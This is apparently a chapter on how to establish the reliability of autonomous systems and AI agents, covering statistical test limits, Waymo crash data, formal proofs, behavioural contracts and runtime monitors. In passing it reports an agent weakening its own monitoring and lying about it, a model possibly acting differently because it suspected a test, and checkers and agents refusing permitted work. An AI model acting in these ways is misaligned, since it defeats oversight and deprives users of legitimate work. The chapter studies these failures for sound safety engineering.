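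If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a 99.9% success rate therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. A single failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, so showing 99.9% would then take about 4,700 runs. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the failure rate that 99.9% allows, still has a 26% chance of failing the first test by failing at least once in 3,000 runs.

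The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. With a constant hazard rate, the upper limit on the failure rate after t hours without a failure is 3/t per hour. Critical aircraft systems often have to average less than one failure per billion hours, and showing that takes three billion failure-free hours. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that many.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

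Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the billion-hour requirement is so strict. Even if a critical system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined possible ways to avoid such long tests. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. If 10,000 copies of software that just met this target were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

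Programmers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but progress slows because the large faults show up early and the small ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after programmers fixed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the amount of testing almost 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

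Another way to make a program more reliable is to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

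Testers can't easily confirm independence for better programs either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about one three-hundredth of its true value.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a reasonable observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

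t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer has no good reason for confidence before a test, and the system completes it without failing, the system has an even chance of lasting as long again and a one in 11 chance of lasting another ten times as long. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can end up more confident than this. However, if the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the observer must already be almost that confident before the test.

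A company's record is weak evidence that its next system will be reliable. If a development method has met its reliability target on all ten previous projects, Laplace's rule of succession still gives a one in 12 chance that it will miss the target on the next, even if the projects are similar enough to compare.

Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were down for no more than three minutes a year. But engineers knew this from years of use in many places, and could not have shown it by testing before the switches went into service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

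Most office work requires far less reliability. An operator who can accept one failed refund in 1,000 can run 3,000 realistic tests fairly cheaply, so for such work, running enough tests is a smaller problem than making them represent the job well.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the same formula to cars. The last column shows how far a fleet would have to drive without an event to establish, with 95% confidence, that its event rate is no higher than that of American drivers.

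| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and measuring how often they occur takes much longer. If the cars' death rate were as low as that of human drivers, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%, and a lower rate would take even more driving to estimate as precisely.

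When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the cars in Google's self-driving project had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became Waymo, whose driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. In September, Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

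Waymo's more detailed figures, for 220.6 million miles through March 2026, imply the following numbers of crashes.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 371 | 66 |
| A serious injury or death | 50 | 3 |

The first two rows contain many events. The injury comparison includes an upward adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 73%. Injury crashes became measurable early, much as Kalra and Paddock's figures suggest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes.

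The evidence on serious injuries is strong for the five cities combined, but its strength varies by city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, so the 3/n limit is easy to apply there.

| City | Waymo miles | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 |

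Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be more than twice the human rate, even though its record there is perfect. Los Angeles is the only city where the upper limit on Waymo's rate is below the human rate.

Waymo's driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to show that their death rate is below the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the national rate, which is only a rough comparison because it covers all roads and vehicles, 270 million miles would include about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists a fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo car in January 2025. One death in 270 million miles, whoever was at fault, gives an upper limit of about 1.8 per 100 million, well above the national rate. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together,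 and the steep fall in the combined figure makes fewer deaths likely but doesn't measure deaths separately.

Independent researchers have confirmed the general result. For the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

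These results apply to one company on the roads it has chosen. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its five cities have little snow. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Crash counts also cover only part of a car's behaviour. Humanoid Liability reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly broke school bus rules in Austin. A car can break such a rule many times before anyone gets hurt, and a crash rate would not reveal it.

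### What a decision loop adds

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, provided the runs are independent. For a car, miles driven are a reasonable substitute for independent runs, because little carries over from one junction to the next. An agent's steps are a much worse substitute, because each step often depends on earlier ones.

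Suppose an agent completes a single run of 100,000 steps without failing. Every step followed from the same task, instructions and early decisions. If the outcome depends mainly on those, the run counts as one test, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95% of runs. If the steps were independent, the limit would be three failures per 100,000 steps, or a 3% chance of failure in a new run of 1,000 steps.

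Many short runs can mislead in the opposite way. A thousand one-hour tests of the Patriot battery would probably not have revealed the clock error that stopped it tracking Scuds after about 20 hours of continuous running. The 3/t formula is valid only if failure is equally likely in every hour, but the Patriot's clock error grew the longer the system ran.

Repeating a task also adds less evidence than running a new one, because runs of the same task tend to agree. If an agent passed all 165 of the GAIA tasks used in the Princeton study five times each, counting all 825 runs separately would give a limit of 0.4% on the failure rate, but the limit for new tasks would be closer to 3/165, or 1.8%.

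Single-step tests also usually start from a correct state, so they would miss the effect that Sinha and colleagues found, in which errors in a model's history make new errors more likely.

Test evidence also loses value when the system or its environment changes. Littlewood and Strigini note that a reliability estimate applies only to the test environment, and that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts after every change. If a provider replaces an agent's model every three months, one continuously running copy collects about 2,200 hours per version. Even with no failures, that is enough to show only a failure rate of at most one per 730 hours.

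Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change is probably too strict, since most of the system is unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, so nobody can calculate how much of the old evidence to keep. The same problem affects Waymo's 270 million miles, which cover more than one version of its software.

### Licensing within tested limits

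Military buyers normally test a system in stages that end with an acceptance test. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that this approach cannot work for autonomous systems, because testers can't cover every situation in which the system will have to make a decision, and the system may keep learning after delivery. He adds that for this purpose the environment "might as well be an adversary", since fog can mislead a sensor as effectively as an enemy can.

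He proposes evidence-based licensure instead. A certifying authority would allow a system to operate only within limits identified during testing, much as a car licence doesn't entitle its holder to drive a heavy truck. Developers would collect evidence throughout development and use, and the authority could extend the licence as the evidence grew.

Tate also wants tests to record why a system acted. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. He thinks certifiers could then trust the system in untested situations, because it acts "for the right reasons".

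The licence is the more convincing half of the proposal because it limits the claim to what the tests covered. Trusting a system in untested situations depends on instruments that reveal its actual reasons. That is a large assumption for agents built on language models, because one of the OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring falsely denied doing so. The paper is a short proposal and reports no trials.

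### Simulation and injected faults

Simulation makes long tests practical. Ten thousand copies of an agent that each finish a task in ten minutes can complete 1.44 million runs in a day. If none of them fails, the limit on the failure rate is about two per million runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 months of testing could show that a system making one decision a day meets even their extreme target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. For the agent above, a person or a program would have to check all 1.44 million results.

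The limit also applies only to the simulated world, so the simulation has to contain whatever causes failures in the real one. Waymo (2023) cites reconstructions of fatal crashes as evidence alongside its road miles. The reconstructions are realistic, but they cover situations in which human drivers crashed and may omit ones that only a computer would handle badly. The agent must also act in the simulation as it would in real use. Claude Fable 5.2 may not have done so on Vending-Bench 2, which it suspected was a test.

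Fault injection, in which testers deliberately break something, makes rare failures quicker to measure. Suppose a search tool returns outdated results in one run out of 10,000, and the agent fails in a fifth of those runs. Ordinary testing would produce about one such failure in 50,000 runs. If testers force the tool to return outdated results in 100 runs, they should see about 20 failures. They can then multiply that 20% failure rate by one in 10,000 to estimate how often the failure would happen in normal use.

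Fault-injection testing requires knowing how often the fault occurs and choosing the right faults to inject. Mars Polar Lander's testers simulated a stuck sensor but not the brief false signal that probably destroyed the lander. The faults also have to reach the system, and in a Princeton test only about 2% of tool calls returned a fault to the agent.

### Searching for failures and starting from bad states

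Testers can let a program choose the test conditions. The program varies the task, the timing or the tool results, keeps the variations that bring the system closer to failure, and varies those again. This can find dangerous combinations that no tester thought of.

A search of this kind finds failures without showing how common they are. To estimate the failure rate, testers have to weight each run by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test. Traffic data may supply the real-use probabilities for cars, but nobody knows how often an office agent will look for a colleague it can't find, as the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" did. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of reliability, because it may have covered the wrong conditions or used a poor measure of how close each run came to failure.

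A related method starts the test after something has already gone wrong. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to put the system into states typical of each stage and test it from there. That would multiply the work, but it can also save some:

P(failure) = P(reaching a bad state) × P(failure from that state)

If one run in 200 reaches a bad state, and one in 200 of those then fails, one run in 40,000 fails overall. Testers can estimate each of the two rates with a few thousand runs, whereas testing whole runs would produce one failure per 40,000 on average.

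The calculation assumes that every failure passes through a bad state the testers can recognise, and that their starting states, including the agent's files and notes, resemble the ones real runs reach. Such tests can reveal failures that a clean start misses. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment, two models that had kept to their goal from a clean start continued GPT-4o mini's drift when they took over its run.

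### Staged deployment

The remaining option is to collect evidence in real use while limiting the damage a failure can do. Waymo first drives a new vehicle with a specialist on board. In new cities, it offers rides without a specialist to employees before the public. An office agent could similarly begin by drafting orders for approval, then place small orders itself, and then larger ones.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula can help decide how fast to expand deployment. If a stage passes without a failure, an observer with no other evidence should give the next stage an even chance of doing the same if it has the same amount of use, and a one in 11 chance if it has ten times as much. These odds are acceptable when a failure means a wrong coffee delivery, but not when it could kill someone.

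Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 270 million, so in this case the early evidence was a good guide. But early stages can also cause harm, as in 2018, when a development vehicle from Uber's self-driving programme struck and killed a pedestrian.

Staged deployment also assumes that the problems of large-scale use will show up in small-scale use. Testing one ordering agent in an otherwise human supply chain would not show how four of them interact. Somebody has to notice each failure before the next expansion. The regulatory assistant with its outdated 72-hour rule could pass through every stage without a complaint.

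## Proving that a whole run stays within bounds

Tests and staged deployment only sample a system's possible runs. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but it needs a precise requirement and an accurate description of what each step can do.

### Requirements on a whole run

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent must never spend more than $2,000 in total, and it must file a receipt after every payment. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this becomes

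G (total ≤ 2000) ∧ G (payment → F receipt)

G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

The spending limit is a "never" condition, which computer scientists call a safety property. An agent that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing it does later can change that. The receipt rule is an "eventually" condition, or liveness property. A missing receipt doesn't break the rule while the run continues, because the agent might still file it. The log of an unfinished run can therefore prove that the agent has overspent, but not that it has failed to file a receipt.

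A deadline solves this problem. If the agent must file each receipt within five steps, a violation also occurs at a definite moment. Another solution is to wait for the end of the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs. In this logic, a missing receipt would count as pending until the session closes and as a failure after that.

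### When checking each step is enough

Checking every step guarantees that a run never violates a condition, provided the condition holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. This is proof by induction, and such a condition is called an inductive invariant.

Suppose the payment software allows any payment of up to $500. If the agent makes five payments of $450, each one passes, but the total is $2,250. The check does not preserve the limit on the total, because a permitted $500 payment can raise the total from $1,800 to $2,300.

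Now suppose the software keeps a running total and allows a payment only if the new total would be at most $2,000. The total starts at zero. At each step, the software either refuses the payment, which leaves the total unchanged, or allows it after confirming that the new total is within the limit. The total therefore never exceeds $2,000, however many payments the agent attempts. The proof does not depend on which payments the language model proposes. The O'Reilly essay's claim that correct steps can add up to a wrong run therefore applies to the $500 check but not to the running total.

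The $500 check would also work if the software allowed only four payments. Proving this requires a stronger condition than the limit itself, namely that after n payments the total is at most 500n, and n is never more than 4. In complicated systems, finding a stronger condition that every step preserves is often the hardest part of the proof.

The running-total proof also assumes that nothing changes the total between the check and the payment. If two agents share the budget and both check it when the total is $1,800, each may then pay $150, bringing the total to $2,100. Giving the agents separate budgets of $1,200 and $800 avoids this. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes "conservation laws" to keep the budgets an agent passes on to others within its own. It also notes that stopping a model mid-call would require support from the model's provider. A call that starts within a budget can therefore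 finish over it, unless the software first reserves the most the call could cost.

### Reachability analysis for neural controllers

A payment changes the total by a known amount, but the effect of a neural network that steers a vehicle is harder to calculate. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual setting, in which a network controls a physical system that engineers have modelled with differential equations. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states through the decision loop:

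1. Describe every state in which a run may start, such as a car 40 to 42 metres behind another and travelling at 20 to 21 metres per second.
2. Calculate a range that certainly contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a set that certainly contains every state the car could reach before the next command.
4. Check whether that set includes an unsafe state, such as a gap of less than five metres.
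5. Take the set of states at the time of the next command and repeat from step 2 until the end of the chosen period.

If none of the calculated sets includes an unsafe state, no run from those starting states becomes unsafe during the period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones.

This safety margin can itself grow. Suppose a vehicle is up to one metre off its path on either side, and at each step the controller corrects half of the offset. After one step, the true range is half a metre on either side. A crude analysis calculates the ranges of the offsets (−1 to 1) and the corrections (−0.5 to 0.5) separately and adds them to get −1.5 to 1.5. This range includes impossible cases, such as a vehicle on the far right that steers further right. After ten steps the vehicle is within a millimetre of its path, but the calculated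 range extends 58 metres to either side. In the feedback recursion from earlier, a is 0.5 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the analysis.

Better tools keep track of how commands depend on states, or divide the starting set into small pieces and analyse each one. The computation needed for division grows quickly. For example, dividing each of six state variables into ten ranges produces a million pieces.

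Researchers compare such tools every year in ARCH-COMP, which they call a friendly competition. The 2025 round of its neural-controller category had five tools and 12 benchmark problems (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers the 2026 round. The controllers are typically feedforward networks, which keep no memory between inputs. Problems in this field also tend to be small, such as keeping a car at a safe distance or a pendulum upright, and researchers supply the equations of motion. If developers retrain the network, they have to repeat the analysis.

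Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, but a barrier certificate can cover runs of any length. It is a function that is negative in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases during a step. The system therefore cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, by the same induction as for the running total. In the example above, let x be the vehicle's offset, and suppose an offset of three metres or more is unsafe. The function x² − 4 is at most −3 at the start and at least 5 in any unsafe state, and it never increases because each step halves x. The crude range analysis, by contrast, would report a possible accident after three steps.

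It is difficult to find such a function and check it over the whole region. Failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) assumes that the controller has no memory and that a slight change in its input never makes its output jump. An agent built on a language model violates both assumptions, since its context is a memory and one changed word can make it call a different tool.

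### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Without equations for how an agent behaves, researchers have turned to an older idea from software engineering, in which each part of a program states what it requires and what it promises in return. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a contract for an agent with four components:

- preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts
- invariants, which restrict the states it may be in
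- governance rules, which restrict its actions, for example through a spending limit
- recovery measures, which apply after certain violations

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. One violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, while the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers in time. Three numbers, p, δ and k, specify how well an agent must comply. With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent must have at least a 95% chance of getting through a session without breaking any hard rule. It must also have at least a 95% chance that, whenever it satisfies fewer than 90% of its soft rules, it returns to at least 90% within three steps.

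Bhardwaj claims that recovery turns an exponential decline in compliance into a linear one. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99 and recovers from 95% of violations. The chance of 100 steps without a violation is 37%, but the chance of 100 steps without an *unrecovered* violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. This linear formula is only a lower bound. Under the same assumptions, the exact chance after n steps is (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ, which still declines exponentially, but more slowly than without recovery. After 2,000 steps it is 37%, while the lower bound has reached zero. The 95% is also a weaker result than the 37% for 100 steps, because it allows violations that the agent later corrects. That may be acceptable for a rude email, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

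The contract also comes with a composite drift score. With the default weights from the sequel, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the score at step t is

D(t) = 0.6 × (1 − C(t)) + 0.4 × J(t)

C is the weighted share of rules the agent satisfies. J, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a well-behaved reference session. If an agent divided its actions equally between searching and answering in the reference session but now only answers, J is 0.31. If it also breaks one of ten equally weighted rules, its score is 0.06 + 0.12, or 0.18.

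Bhardwaj sees a change in the mix of actions as an early warning, because it can happen before the agent breaks any rule. The mix can also change because users have started asking for different things. The score is poorly suited to detecting rare but serious violations, since breaking one of 12 equally weighted rules adds only 0.05 to it, even if the rule is a hard one.

### The drift bound

To predict the score over time, Bhardwaj uses a standard equation for a quantity that random noise disturbs and a corrective force pulls back:

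dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is how fast the agent drifts without correction, γ is how strongly enforcing the contract pulls it back, and σ is the size of the noise dW. The equation is a continuous version of the feedback recursion. In the long run, D averages α/γ, and the chance that it exceeds this average by more than η at any given moment is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). If α = 0.05, γ = 0.25 and σ = 0.05, the average is 0.2, and the chance that D is above 0.4 at a given moment is at most 1.8%.

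The mathematics is standard, but it guarantees little about an agent. Both papers emphasise that the expected drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but the score can't exceed 1 by definition, so this condition rules nothing out. The 1.8% also applies only to a single moment. In this model, noise will push the score above 0.4 if the run is long enough, so the bound does not show that the score stays below 0.4 for a whole run.

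The equation is also an assumption. It holds only if enforcement pulls an agent back in proportion to how far the agent has drifted, and Bhardwaj introduces it only for the J part of the score. The sequel states that none of its experiments estimates α, γ or σ.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, the measured drift stayed below 0.27 across 1,980 sessions with seven models. With the default weights, an agent with a perfectly normal mix of actions could score 0.27 while breaking 45% of its rules.

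In the main comparison, agents with a contract had its rules in their prompt. A language model checked every reply against 12 rules, and the software prompted the agent once to correct a reply that broke a soft rule. The other agents got the same tasks without the rules or the corrections. In the main result, the contract software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, while the other set-up detected none. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede in the sequel that the other set-up had no means of detecting any. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of telling a model the rules.

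Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. The software recorded violations but did not prompt the agent to correct them, so "hard" described only how serious a rule was, and agents could still break it.

### Chains of agents

Contracts are meant to let us prove properties of a chain of agents from what is known about each agent. When agent A passes its work to agent B, Bhardwaj requires A's output to be of the type B accepts, to satisfy B's preconditions, and to keep satisfying them after A has recovered from a violation. These conditions would have exposed the gap in the travel booking program, where no component's specification included the arrival time.

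A fourth condition is that B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow. The theorem therefore does not cover many sensible designs, such as a payments agent followed by an auditor that may not make payments, although these designs may still work well.

When each agent meets its contract only with some probability, the first paper multiplies the probabilities to get a figure for the whole chain. Five agents that each meet their contract with probability 0.95, with four handovers at 0.98, give 0.71. This assumes that agents fail independently, which the sequel tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, while the second agent's model varied.

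| Second agent's model | Both succeed, by multiplying | Both succeed, observed | Both fail, by multiplying | Both fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 38% | 60% | 15% | 36% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 30% | 48% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B (another company) | 39% | 58% | 14% | 33% |

When both agents ran on the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. This could be partly because the second agent received the first one's bad work. But their failures were also associated in set-ups where they never saw each other's output. Running the agents on different models weakened the association, but choosing models from different companies made no consistent further difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't show whether different skills or different blind spots helped.

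For a chain in which both agents must succeed, multiplying their success rates predicts 38% success in the table, but the pair achieved 60%. Multiplying is too optimistic when one agent serves as a backup for the other, since it predicts that both will fail on 15% of tasks and they did on 36%. The sequel proves both results, but the framing in its abstract is misleading because it presents multiplication as an error that works against the operator, which is not true of this chain. Multiplying can still be too optimistic for a chain if the agents tend to fail on different tasks.

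The sequel's certificate requires no assumption about how failures are related. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The first agent then succeeds while the second fails on 13.5% of tasks, and the same is true of the first and third. In the worst case, these two sets of tasks don't overlap, so all three agents succeed on at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5, or 33%, of tasks. Without the figures for pairs, the worst case would be zero.

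For larger groups, the calculation becomes a linear program, which a computer solves. With m agents there are 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure. The program considers every assignment of probabilities to these patterns that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and finds the lowest chance that every agent succeeds. For four agents that ran the same 717 tasks, this lower bound was 25% using the results for single agents and pairs, and 41% after the researchers added the results for groups of three. All four actually succeeded on 53% of the tasks.

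This method is sound, but its practical value depends on what an operator can measure. An operator who has run all four agents together can use those results directly, as Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend. For example, 717 tasks with 53% success would give a lower limit of about 50%. The linear program is for operators who cannot run all four together, but running every group of three on the same tasks is rarely much easier. The certificate also assumes that the tasks are independent. Its statistical claim covers only one mix of tasks, one arrangement of agents and one version of each model, so a model update invalidates it.

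A second certificate is for teams that check results as they arrive and stop testing when the results look good, which would bias an ordinary confidence limit. It works like a series of bets that a chain succeeds more than, say, 80% of the time. The stake starts at 1. With a suitable bet, each success multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure halves it. If the true rate never exceeds 80%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter when the team looks. Twenty-six successes in a row would be enough to reach 20 and receive the certificate. Later failures don't revoke it, and the researchers confirmed that it stayed valid through 340 in a row. The certificate is still correct about the past evidence, but the system can drift after it is issued.

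### Temporal contracts in ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against contracts, which are rules written in temporal logic. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, if the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised amount. If the service fails, then under the contract the problem lies with the surroundings rather than the agent.

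ContrAgent turns each rule into a small machine with a limited number of states. For a rule that refunds require approval, the states might be "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated". The current state and a few counters record everything about the past that matters to the rule, so checking each new call against this record is enough to protect the whole run. In one demonstration, an agent made three transfers when the rule allowed two. ContrAgent caught the violation, which a check on each call in isolation would have missed because each transfer was legitimate on its own.

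Software can guarantee a "never" condition about tool calls by refusing every call that would break it, provided the software sees every call. ContrAgent can't guarantee an "eventually" condition this way. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation, ContrAgent can remind it and record a failure if the session ends without one, but it can't make the agent send it.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with written procedures. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

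| Set-up | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The success rate with ContrAgent still dropped to 68%, because checking an agent's calls doesn't make the agent better at completing tasks.

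These results are more convincing than those for Agent Behavioral Contracts, because Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with agents that also knew the rules. ContrAgent's verdicts also don't depend on a language model's judgement. But it can check only what appears in calls, results, counters and simple text patterns, so it can't assess, as Bhardwaj's judge can, whether a reply is professional in tone.

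A correct check also depends on a complete set of rules. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that SOPBench classed as unsafe, their contracts caught 75%. They attribute almost all the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, because correcting the most influential input to the checks raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. A language model helped translate the rules from ordinary language into logic, and people reviewed the resulting contracts. Nobody has shown that such translations are reliable without review.

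### What a proof leaves open

The running-total proof covers only payments that the software counts. If the agent can also type a company card number into a website, or if the bank adds a currency fee, the company may spend more than $2,000 even though the proof is correct. ContrAgent also depends on the surrounding software to report events accurately. Similarly, a proof that Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines only after a touchdown signal would not have protected the lander against false signals.

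A proof also doesn't show that the condition captures the purpose. Even if the regulatory assistant's summaries were proven to always match its document store, analysts would still read the superseded 72-hour deadline. A condition can be too strict as well. On τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of service, but these figures fell to 0% when runs that broke a rule counted as failures. Almost every successful run had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures rose to between 19% and 59%. Which figures are more meaningful depends on why the company has the rule, and the logic doesn't include that reason.

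Finally, an agent can satisfy every condition and still be useless, like the delivery robot that never leaves its depot. An agent that never pays anyone keeps its total below $2,000 and never owes a receipt. Adding a condition that it eventually pays every valid invoice would reveal the failure but wouldn't make the agent pay. The second language model in the SOPBench test caused much the same problem, because it also blocked most of the permitted work.

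An agent that refuses too much work can still have a perfect record of staying within bounds. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, addresses this problem by including acceptable outcomes in the contract alongside prohibitions. An agent may decline to act if it lacks the required evidence, but the operator tracks how often it declines when it could have acted. Song offers no proofs and no controlled experiment, but this measure is a useful complement to a proof.

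## Detecting and correcting deviations during operation

A contract can rule out only the deviations that somebody thought to forbid. Operators therefore have to notice other deviations while a system is running, step in before they do much harm, and return the system to a sound state. Runtime monitors are programs that do part of this work by checking the system's behaviour against stated conditions as it runs, but they can check only the information they receive.

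### Loud and quiet failures

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the services that run language models, calls a failure loud if it produces an error code, a crash or a timeout, and silent if it returns a normal success code with the wrong content. Ordinary monitoring detects loud failures, so engineers report and fix them, but few silent ones reach incident records. A short list of known silent failures is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

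An error signal may exist but never reach a person in a form they can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers 22 incidents in an agent system in everyday use, counts at least 28 occasions when this happened. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as engineers added defences.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents catch bad results from their own tools, using six models on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Once in each run, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter or returned a plausible wrong value. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

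| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The 58.8% overstates how often agents spotted the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they were equally likely to report a problem without recognising the error when the value was wrong, they recognised only about 44% of wrong values. However, the 58.8% excludes any agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it.

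Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, but the rate at which they detected wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models trained to reason had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts, and they changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. The models tested include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind current models, so newer agents may do better.

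### Detecting a changed error rate

Some deviations show up only as a higher rate of errors. Suppose an agent that handles refund claims normally gets 2% of them wrong. The operator wants to know quickly if that rate rises, without reacting every time a few extra errors occur by chance.

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this by keeping a running score. After each decision, the monitor calculates how likely the result would be at a raised error rate, divides this by how likely it would be at the normal rate, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score:

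new score = max(0, old score + ln(P(result at raised rate) / P(result at normal rate)))

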